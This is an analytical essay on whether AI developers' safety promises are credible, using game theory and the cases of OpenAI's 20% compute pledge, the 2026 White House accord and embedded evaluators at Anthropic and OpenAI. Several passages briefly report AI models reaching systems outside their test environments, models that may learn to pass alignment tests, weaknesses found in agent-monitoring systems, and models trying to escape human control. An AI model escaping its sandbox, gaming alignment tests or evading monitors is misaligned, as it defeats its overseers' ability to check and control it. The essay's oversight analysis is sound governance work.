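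His plan had three steps. The first was to admit embedded outside evaluators, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. The second was for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and the third was for governments to seek agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic promised to take only the first step alone, and slowing down depended on coordination.

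The other leaders agreed within hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman said he agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct.

These statements do not show which game the developers are in. In both tables, each developer gets 4 if all pace and 2 if all race, so a developer in either game would prefer a joint slowdown to a race and would say so. A developer that secretly planned to race would have even more reason to urge the others to slow down.

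In an earlier open letter, published in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months. According to Felstead, the letter drew tens of thousands of signatures, but no company paused because none could be confident that the others would. Musk signed it, and four months later he announced his own AI company, xAI. This doesn't prove he was insincere, since a sincere stag hunter would also have raced once nobody had paused. But by Aumann's argument, we would expect the same from someone who had meant to race all along.

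A company's position in the race affects how to interpret its call for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning when Amodei wrote the essay. If everyone slows by the same amount, the leader keeps its lead, so the proposal went against Anthropic's interest less than it would have for a company in third place. By the same reasoning, Altman's agreement is slightly more informative, since Karpf thought OpenAI was losing to Anthropic. But a company that is behind may also hope a slowdown will give it time to catch up.

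Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Waiting would not prove this, because a sincere developer that expected its rivals to race would also wait. But Altman weakened this excuse for OpenAI when he said the company did not need a new law or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety.

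Anthropic did slow down somewhat. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), the company announced on November 30 that it had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, which removes the explanation that made OpenAI's pauses hard to interpret. Still, outsiders cannot tell when the training would otherwise have begun, and even a fairly careless company could accept a delay of a month or two.

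Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models. Small steps like this suit a stag hunt. If rivals don't follow, Anthropic has lost only two weeks, and if they do, each company has more reason to trust the others to keep to a longer wait. But a company's willingness to wait two weeks is poor evidence that it would wait a year.

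What a company does between announcements also affects what its rivals expect. Amodei argues for staying in front because the leader can pull the rest of the industry toward better practices. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's racing also induces others to race. In the stag hunt, every sign that Anthropic is speeding up lowers its rivals' estimate of p, so an essay about pacing helps only if it raises that estimate by more than those signs lowered it.

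### Promises that depend on what others do

In a prisoner's dilemma, an unconditional commitment by one developer to pace does not lead the other to pace. If A irrevocably commits to pace, B gets 4 by pacing and 5 by racing, so B races. The computer scientist Adam Kalai and three colleagues showed in 2010 that a conditional commitment can work. Suppose A binds itself to pace if B paces and to race if B races. B then gets 4 by pacing and 2 by racing, so it paces.

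If both developers make their promises conditional, each may end up waiting for the other. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler procedure, designed for AI agents. Each agent proposes what it will do, sees the other's proposal and then accepts or rejects the joint plan, which is binding only if both accept. If both propose pacing, they each get 4 if both accept. If either rejects, they play the ordinary game, where they race and each get 2. Both therefore have reason to accept, and neither risks pacing alone.

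In this procedure, the software makes the agents carry out a plan they have accepted. AI companies have no comparable mechanism, and after both had agreed not to race, each would still gain by racing (a payoff of 5 instead of 4).

Monitoring can partly replace enforcement. Suppose B monitors A, catches it racing halfway through the period, and immediately starts racing too. A gets 5 for half the period and 2 for the rest, an average of 3.5, which is less than the 4 it would get by pacing. B, which paced for the first half, averages 1. Each developer now does best to pace if it is at least two-thirds confident that the other will, so monitoring has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. This works as long as B catches the cheating before two-thirds of the period has passed. The calculation assumes that A loses its advantage once B responds. If a few months of secret racing gave A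 a permanent lead, B would have to catch it much sooner. That may be difficult, since Anthropic itself says that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

Antitrust law makes such agreements risky. Felstead explains that US courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output, whatever the reasons for them, and that a joint pause might count as one. A company that pauses alone faces little legal risk because it has made no agreement. Notifying rivals, verifying their conduct and punishing defectors would make a joint pause hold, but would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety, so AI companies can't count on a safety defense.

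The statements of September 12 led to a lawsuit within a week. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four paying subscribers accused the companies of coordinating a slowdown that would reduce the value of their subscriptions. The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own. The experiments suggest that an exchange of promises works better than a single announcement, but an exchange is also easier to portray as an agreement.

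### Clauses that depend on competitors

Instead of making an agreement, each company can write conditions into its own safety framework, and several have. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen frameworks published by October 2025 explicitly or implicitly measured risk against competitors' models. The six belonged to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

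Most of these clauses only let a developer do less. OpenAI, for instance, may relax its safeguards in response to a careless rival, but promises to remain more protective than that rival. Meta's highest threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so another company's dangerous model could keep Meta's model below the threshold.

The argument for such clauses is that if anyone can already use a dangerous model, extra safeguards on a similar one do little to make the world safer. Williams and colleagues grant that this is intuitive but give several reasons to doubt it. Companies struggle to measure their own models' abilities, let alone a rival's, and may not know what safeguards the rival has. Some harms grow with the number of people using poorly protected models. Criminals could also combine two models with different strengths. They add that a regulator would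 hardly let an aviation company relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

They also warn that standards could slip gradually. If companies take turns relaxing their safeguards, and everyone accepts each 5% increase in risk, ten steps raise the risk by 63%. Standards could also collapse suddenly if one careless company gives all the others an excuse to relax at once.

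A clause of this kind and a conditional commitment of Kalai's kind both allow a developer to race if a rival races. Kalai's also requires the developer to pace if its rivals do, which gives them a reason to pace. A clause that only permits relaxation gives rivals nothing in return for pacing.

Anthropic included promises of both sorts when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The most cooperative is its promise to delay its own models until it matches its rivals' safeguards, which applies only if all competitors with highly capable models can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk. In version 3.0, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any clearly better safeguard that a rival adopts, if it could do so at similar cost, though not necessarily by delaying anything. Where that cost condition is met, the promise ties Anthropic to the rival with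 the best safeguards instead of the one with the worst.

The promise to delay is weak because it requires strong evidence that all competitors are careful. Anthropic is released from it if even one competitor is careless, or is careful but cannot prove it. Suppose there are three rivals, all careful, and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of finding strong enough evidence about each. It will find that evidence for all three only 51% of the time. A rival deciding whether to pace therefore has about an even chance that Anthropic will feel bound to respond, and Anthropic might also amend the policy first.

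A developer could reduce this problem by responding in proportion, for example by relaxing only the safeguard that a rival lacks and restoring it when the rival catches up. It could also say in advance what evidence from a rival it would accept, so that rivals would know what they had to do to get a slowdown in return. Anthropic's policy leaves this to the company's "best judgment".

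## Two promises put through all the checks

We already know how OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power for safety research turned out, while the White House accord of September 2026 has barely begun. In both cases, suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the developer is careful.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on "superalignment", meaning ways to control AI that is much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI aimed to solve the core technical problems in four years and wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down in the announcement, OpenAI wrote that it would spread the 20% over the four years and that it expected other teams to contribute too.

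The 20% figure could mean very different amounts. Suppose the computing power OpenAI had secured by then could do 100 units of work a year. The promise could mean 20 units every year, or 20 units in total over four years, which is 5 a year. If OpenAI's computing power then doubled annually, those 5 units would fall from 5% of its capacity in the first year to about 0.6% in the fourth.

Only OpenAI could choose between these readings. It made the promise in a blog post, with no yearly targets and no duty to report. The promise covered four years, so OpenAI could also answer any complaint before July 2027 by saying the rest was still to come.

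Talk alone could not make this promise believable. It was not self-committing, because being believed helped OpenAI hire researchers but did not make its chips any less valuable for building products. It was not self-signaling either, because the announcement was also a job advertisement, and a company that planned to give the team very little would still have wanted recruits to expect a lot.

OpenAI gave up almost nothing when it made the promise. To keep it, the company would have to give up resources over time, and it could stop partway through. There was good reason to expect pressure to stop. That May, Altman had told a Senate hearing that OpenAI was so short of chips it would be better off if people used its products less.

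The pledge carried some information, because a careless developer could have announced the team without naming a figure, which would have been safer, and none of OpenAI's main rivals made a comparable promise. Still, a careless developer would have had two good reasons to make the same pledge. OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for researchers who cared about safety, and governments were deciding how strictly to regulate AI.

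Only people inside OpenAI could see how it divided its chips. The team's leaders would know if the computing power failed to arrive, and they could punish the company by resigning and saying why. Customers and regulators would probably learn nothing until someone spoke out, so the fear of losing their trust did little to restrain the company.

The promise was made in something close to a prisoner's dilemma. Every developer can use published safety research, but only the developer doing the research gives up chips for it. If all the leading companies gave up a fifth of their chips, none would fall behind, yet each would still gain by quietly giving less. The dilemma is milder than it would be for a pause, because some of the research also helps a company control its own products. OpenAI's promise did not depend on what its rivals did, so it gave them no reason to match it.

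Suppose 30% of careful developers in OpenAI's position would have made such a promise, and 20% of careless ones. By Bayes' rule, the listener's belief that OpenAI is careful should rise from 30% to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.14), or about 39%.

In July 2023, the detection check would have raised the most doubt, because outsiders had no way to tell whether OpenAI was delivering the computing power. A reader could have asked OpenAI to report each quarter how much computing power the team had used, and treated a refusal as a warning.

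### What became of the 20%

Sutskever and Leike announced their departures within hours of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team that week, less than a year after announcing it. After Leike complained publicly about the lack of computing power, Fortune's Jeremy Kahn reported that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and never came close to giving it 20%. Kahn cited about half a dozen people who had worked on the team or alongside it.

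Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. In July, five senators asked OpenAI whether it would honor the promise. On August 1, Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed, as it had said the year before, to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety work across the whole company.

This promise differed from the one in the blog post. Altman was right that OpenAI had expected several teams to contribute. But the 2023 text was about controlling superintelligent AI, whereas "safety work" could include filtering harmful requests to ChatGPT, which OpenAI would have to do anyway. He gave no figure for what the superalignment team had received.

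The consequences for OpenAI were mild. It lost several well-known safety researchers and had to answer the senators' letter, but investors valued it at $157 billion that October.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some had been on the losing side of a fight over resources, so their account is not proof. But Leike made the central complaint under his own name. If reports like these would emerge about 20% of careful developers that had made such a promise and 60% of careless ones, the listener's belief that OpenAI is careful falls from 39% to about 18%, well below its level before OpenAI promised anything.

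### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the accord on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, president Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord is named after "super intelligence", the term Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use instead of "artificial intelligence".

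The text fits on one page, with the signatures on another. It describes four layers of oversight for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure somebody fixes any problems.
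3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. A committee of independent directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and oversees the fixes.

Connor Martin negotiated binding national security agreements with companies when he worked at the US Treasury. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he points out that the companies in the pact wrote only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. They used "will" for just one promise, to meet regularly about standards. Government lawyers would strike "believe" and "should" from an agreement, he says, because nobody could show that a company had broken a promise worded that way.

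He is right about those words, but the signatories also made a firmer statement. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes them as saying in closing that, whether or not the law requires the controls and audits, "each of our companies are committed to doing this", so a company that never hired an auditor would have broken its word.

The September text had no deadlines, but the White House published some on December 3, after a meeting between the companies and the administration's AI task force. By December 31, each company is to form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The promise about the board is weaker because, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external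 auditor*, the companies only "will aim" to have a committee of independent directors meet by January 31 to review compliance.

Stan notes that the auditors don't have to finish by any set date. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if it received no findings for years. The promise isn't legally binding, so each signatory can also reinterpret or drop it.

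### What signing reveals about the signatories

The promise to adopt controls isn't self-signaling, because a careless company would also like the public to think that outsiders are checking its models. The promise to meet about standards is more believable without penalties, because a company that expects the standards to become law wants to be present when its rivals write them. But careful and careless companies both have this reason to attend, since a careful company may want to strengthen the standards and a careless one may want to weaken them. Listeners can therefore believe that the meetings will happen, but they learn little about whether the companies attending are careful.

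Signing required almost nothing of the companies, but carrying out the accord will require a good deal more of some than of others. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI's board has had a safety committee since 2024. For these two companies, the accord mostly repeats what they were doing or had promised. xAI, which received a D- for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's July index, has more to change. An auditor with real access to xAI's models would therefore be stronger evidence of a change than another evaluator at Anthropic.

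A careless company would almost certainly have signed. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside their test environments. Turning down the president's invitation soon afterwards would have attracted more attention than accepting it. Microsoft and Amazon, which both have safety frameworks, did not sign, but this is weak evidence of carelessness because they may have had other reasons to stay out.

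A careless company could also keep the promise fairly cheaply. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both comply, one with a demanding audit and the other with a narrow one by the firm that helped design its controls. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, so she stands to gain if companies may hire only accredited assessors, but anyone can confirm that the definitions are missing.

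### Who could punish a breach

Outsiders will easily be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but that reveals less than the auditor's findings would. They may not see the findings, because under the accord these go to the company's own directors.

The accord has no penalties. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism and that Trump, who opposes new federal AI legislation, praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". A promise that is only morally binding relies on guilt, which is a weak restraint on a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in spending commitments.

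Trump also compared the document to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The comparison overstates the document's force, since courts can enforce the US Constitution against the government. When asked about bad actors, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could catch them. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices what companies tell consumers.

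Some indirect enforcement is possible. A company that announces that an independent auditor is checking its models is making a factual claim about the present, which consumer-protection law handles much better than a promise about the future. A state could sue if the claim was misleading. Federal officials can also punish a company they think has embarrassed the president, but the punishment would be for disloyalty to the administration, which may have little to do with safety.

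### Which game the accord belongs to

The four layers are a much smaller burden than slowing down, and each company has its own reasons to want its models to stop breaking into other people's computers. Most signatories would probably adopt some version of the layers whatever their rivals did, so this part of the accord hardly involves a dilemma.

The accord doesn't settle what a company does if an auditor finds something alarming just before a release. The signatories promised to fix problems, but not to delay the model while they did so. Ee and O'Brien found a similar gap in the 2023 White House commitments. Martin argues that a company has a business reason to move resources into safety only when an extra dollar there brings in at least what it would if spent on more capable models. The accord changes neither return, so if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, they will keep racing.

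If they are in a stag hunt, the meetings could do more good, because they might make each company more confident that the others will pace. Martin adds that Trump's signature could plausibly be read as a sign that federal antitrust officials would tolerate cooperation on safety. That would remove one obstacle to a joint slowdown, but it would not stop private lawsuits like the one paying subscribers filed in September.

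### The case that the accord matters

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls the accord a path toward a standard for self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step". Before the accord, each company described its oversight in its own terms. Now six have signed the same short list, so a journalist or a large customer can ask each of them who its auditor is, what the auditor may look at, and when its directors last met about oversight.

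A formal internal team could also help employees whose warnings lead to no action. When two OpenAI employees told executives that monitoring was inadequate, the executives were free to prioritize the release schedule. Under the accord, someone would be responsible for checking the monitoring and would report to directors as well as executives.

The administration has also followed up. According to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026), the task force includes the vice president and the treasury secretary, and within ten weeks of the signing it got the companies to accept deadlines. Many voluntary promises take longer than that to get any deadline.

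The accord could also become the basis of a law. Its signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to codify the steps, and California has turned voluntary frameworks into a legal duty. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to work.

But a voluntary accord can become a reason not to pass a law. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If Congress takes Sacks's view, the accord could delay the law needed to enforce it. Trump's opposition to legislation makes that delay more likely while he is in office.

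The benefits in this case come from what the accord may lead companies and lawmakers to do later. A company's signature gives a listener hardly any reason to think better of it. Suppose 95% of careful developers and 85% of careless ones would sign if the president invited them. A listener who saw a 30% chance that a company was careful would, after it signed, raise that to 0.285/(0.285 + 0.595), or about 32%.

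The December 31 deadline will provide better evidence. Suppose that 70% of careful signatories, but only 25% of careless ones, would choose an auditor with broad access and the right to publish. If a company does this, the listener's belief that it is careful should rise from 32% to about 57%. If 5% of careful signatories and 20% of careless ones would fail to hire anyone on time, a missed deadline should lower that belief from 32% to about 11%. Hiring an auditor on undisclosed terms should barely change it.

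### The results side by side

| Check | OpenAI's computing power, July 2023 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is promised? | 20% of an unclear total, over four years | Four layers of oversight, with a few dates added in December |
| Who can change it? | OpenAI | Each company, for itself |
| Could talk alone inform? | No | Only about meeting to set standards |
| What had it cost when made? | Almost nothing, with installments to follow | Almost nothing, with installments to follow |
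| Would a careless developer promise too? | Quite possibly | Almost certainly |
| Who could detect a breach? | OpenAI's staff | Anyone, if a company hires no auditor; mainly insiders, if the audit is poor |
| Who could punish it? | Staff, by leaving and speaking out | Nobody directly; states, if a company misleads the public |
| Which game? | Close to a prisoner's dilemma | Hardly a dilemma for the layers; unsettled for slowing down |
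| Belief that the developer is careful, starting at 30% | 39%, then 18% after the reports | 32% |

Two careful assessors could agree on every row but the last, because the likelihoods are judgments. For OpenAI's promise, an assessor who thinks only 10% of careless developers would risk naming a figure should go from 30% to 56%. One who thinks the recruiting motive was strong enough for careless developers to promise as often as careful ones should stay at 30%. For the accord, if 60% of careless developers would sign rather than 85%, the result rises from 32% to 40%.

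The assessors could also disagree about how to read an ambiguous promise. One might judge OpenAI by the most natural reading of "20%", because recruits relied on it. The other might hold OpenAI only to the least that the words require, and so conclude that the reports of 2024 showed bad faith but not yet a breach. On the accord, they are likely to disagree mainly about whether Congress will pass a federal law. An assessor who expects a law has reason to expect the companies to build serious controls early, since they would need them anyway. One who expects no law should assume that a careless signatory will do the minimum.

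## How a developer can make a promise more binding

A developer can make its promises more binding without waiting for a regulator. OpenAI, for example, could have made its 2023 promise of computing power much more credible by letting an outsider count the chips. The companies that signed the White House accord could have put up money that they would forfeit if they didn't hire an auditor.

Devices like these let outsiders either detect a broken promise or intervene by blocking a release, refusing an amendment or imposing a loss. In autumn 2026, AI companies began giving outsiders more power to detect broken promises, but they have given them very little power to intervene.

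### Outside evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer and can see much of what its staff see, make a broken promise easier to detect. In the earlier reputation example, a developer whose breaches come to light three times in ten keeps its promise unless breaking it is worth more than 2.7 years of trust. If evaluators raise the detection rate to eight in ten, the limit rises to 7.2 years. Evaluators add little if nobody would punish the breach.

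Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it, and the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors the model.

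In his September 2026 essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would report incidents, examine how the company trains its models, and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI the same day.

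Anthropic acted on its pledge within five weeks. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had started work under the new terms. Mercer (2026), in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, reports that six METR employees received equipment, workspace and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can remove sensitive information in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls within them.

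OpenAI's version was narrower. On November 16, OpenAI named four assessors, each with its own task, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes most of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce describes its own terms in detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
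| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks and how it manages them | Six people; Anthropic can redact but not veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; limits on using what staff tell them |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
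| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment | Six weeks; no publishing of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint about the whole program in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), pointing out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could easily discourage the people with the most to report.

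OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Its agreement with Transluce gives that expectation some support, since the two intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027. But Altman had promised employee-like access, which OpenAI had not delivered by early December. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. He was also glad the program was happening at all, since nobody had forced OpenAI to do it.

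Some of the terms are worth copying. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will publish which requests for access the company refused. It will also give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some directors will read findings that the public cannot. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

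Giving evaluators access takes staff time and creates another route for leaks. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

### What METR found at Anthropic

In a Risk Report published in August 2026, Anthropic argued that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The review came out on October 20, five days after Anthropic announced the new terms, but the reviewers had worked under older ones. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but did not, and it redacted nothing.

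The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. That reason will stop applying as models improve. The reviewers thought the report was far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

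So even a fairly light review showed the public that the published report had made Anthropic's monitoring look better than it was. But it could not establish whether the models were aligned. The reviewers were reading the company's account of its own evidence. Better access would have solved only part of the problem, because a model that scores well on an alignment test may only have learned to pass that test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control.

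Outsiders can reach firmer conclusions about narrower questions. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, which also found new weaknesses.

METR had much more information in November, when it published two assessments based on extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

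Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public report described AI as making the company's research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public wording was therefore accurate but misleading. It was also convenient for Anthropic, whose remaining promise to delay depends partly on whether AI has doubled the pace of progress.

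Readers still had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said that the material could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, had told French readers that the company would not be able to silence the evaluators. They were able to state their conclusions, but Anthropic did limit what they could say about their evidence.

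METR could also do no more about the threshold than publish its opinion. Anthropic still decides whether its models have crossed a line and what to do next. Amodei's comparison to bank examiners fits METR's access much better than its authority, because a bank examiner works for a government that can order the bank to stop.

### The developer can send the evaluators home

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. He also doubts METR's independence, since METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant with ties that close might have to withdraw from an audit.

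I think Gyges is right about evaluators' authority but too pessimistic about their usefulness. METR published unwelcome findings about Anthropic in both October and November. It had raised about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, so it should be able to survive losing one company's cooperation. But it depends on companies for access, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. Criticism from an evaluator that the developer can dismiss therefore deserves more weight than reassurance from the same evaluator.

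A developer could repair much of this without a law. It could fix the evaluators' term in advance, let an outside body choose their successors, give up the right to end the arrangement early, and let a neutral referee rule on disputed redactions. Each step would reduce its control over what the public learns, which a developer with embarrassing secrets should mind more than one without them.

### Giving someone else a veto

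If a developer can change its promise without anyone else's agreement, it can remove a commitment it no longer wants to keep. To prevent this, it could require an outside body's consent for any change that weakens the promise, while staying free to strengthen it alone. If Anthropic had needed the consent of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it only has to consult, it would have had to persuade people who hold no stake in the company before dropping its pause pledge.

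The main danger of a veto is that it locks in mistakes, such as the ambiguous danger thresholds in Anthropic's first policy, though an outside body can still approve good changes. Suppose a developer asks to weaken its promises 20 times, and ten requests correct real mistakes while the other ten only remove an inconvenient duty. The developer could correct none of the mistakes if its promises were unchangeable, and could drop all ten duties if it were free to amend them. An outside body that judged each kind of request correctly eight times in ten would approve eight of the corrections and let the developer drop only two of the duties. The body would need technical staff and enough time to judge that well, so the developer would also have to accept some delay.

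Even when someone can veto amendments, a developer can still ignore the text or interpret it in its own favor. Preventing this requires someone other than management to have power over releases. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it also made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware about the committee's power to halt releases, and commitments to state officials are harder to withdraw than a blog post.

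Directors can fail too. They depend on management for information, so Transluce's unredacted report to the committee could matter. Staff opposition may also defeat them, as it did OpenAI's board after it fired Altman in 2023.

How well a trust binds a developer depends on the rules for changing it. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change its Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Judging such a body requires knowing who can appoint its members, remove them and abolish it. If investors can do all three, the body will probably resist them on small matters but give in over a pause that threatens their money.

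### Money forfeited on breach

A developer could copy Schelling's house buyer by depositing money with a third party, which would give the money away if an independent judge found that the developer had broken its promise.

A developer has to stake more than it would gain from a breach because some breaches go unproved. If a breach gains the developer 100 and the judge finds it proved with probability 0.4, the stake must exceed 100/0.4 = 250 to deter the breach. With 240 at stake, the developer expects to lose 0.4 × 240 = 96, which is less than the 100 it gains.

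The stake must be larger if the judge also wrongly penalizes some developers that kept their promise. If this happens to 5% of them, breaking the promise raises the chance of losing the money by only 35 percentage points, so the stake must exceed 100/0.35, or about 286. A developer that keeps its promise would then lose about 14 on average, and would post the money only if being believed were worth more than that.

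Better detection reduces the stake needed. If embedded evaluators raised the chance of proving a breach from 0.4 to 0.8, and the judge made no mistakes, a stake just above 125 would be enough. Monitoring therefore works best when combined with the power to stop the developer.

The required stake would be large but not absurd. Suppose a breach would gain Anthropic $810 million, or 1% of a year's revenue at its October 2026 rate. If the chance of proving the breach were 0.4, the stake would have to exceed about $2 billion to make the breach unprofitable. No frontier developer appears to have posted a comparable stake.

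A forfeit, like reputation, may work in an ordinary year but fail when a rival is about to overtake the developer. If the gain from a breach rises from 100 to 500, the stake must exceed 1,250 to deter it.

The developer also must not choose the judge alone, change the promise after putting up the money, or send the forfeited money to its own foundation. The promise must be definite enough for the judge to rule on. "We will publish the auditor's report by June 30" suits a forfeit well, but the judge would have to guess whether the developer had broken a promise like "we will pause if the risk is unacceptable."

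### Contracts with customers and partners

A developer can also write its promise into contracts, so that a customer, cloud provider or lender can sue if the developer breaks it. This gives the promise an enforcer and takes little work to set up, since large buyers already negotiate terms. But buyers will mostly enforce promises that protect them, a limit that also applies to reputation.

A developer and a customer may both prefer to drop a promise to hold back a dangerous model. Suppose the customer could claim 20 in damages and the developer would gain 100 by releasing the model. The developer can offer the customer 30 to waive the claim, which leaves both better off, but the people the model endangers have no say. The claim should therefore belong to someone who would not gain from the release and has no right to sell a waiver, such as a charity set up to enforce the promise.

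Contract law also limits the amounts. American courts generally enforce a sum agreed in advance if it is a reasonable estimate of the harm from a breach, but not if its purpose is to punish. A $2 billion forfeit would therefore need careful drafting.

### Promises that wait for rivals

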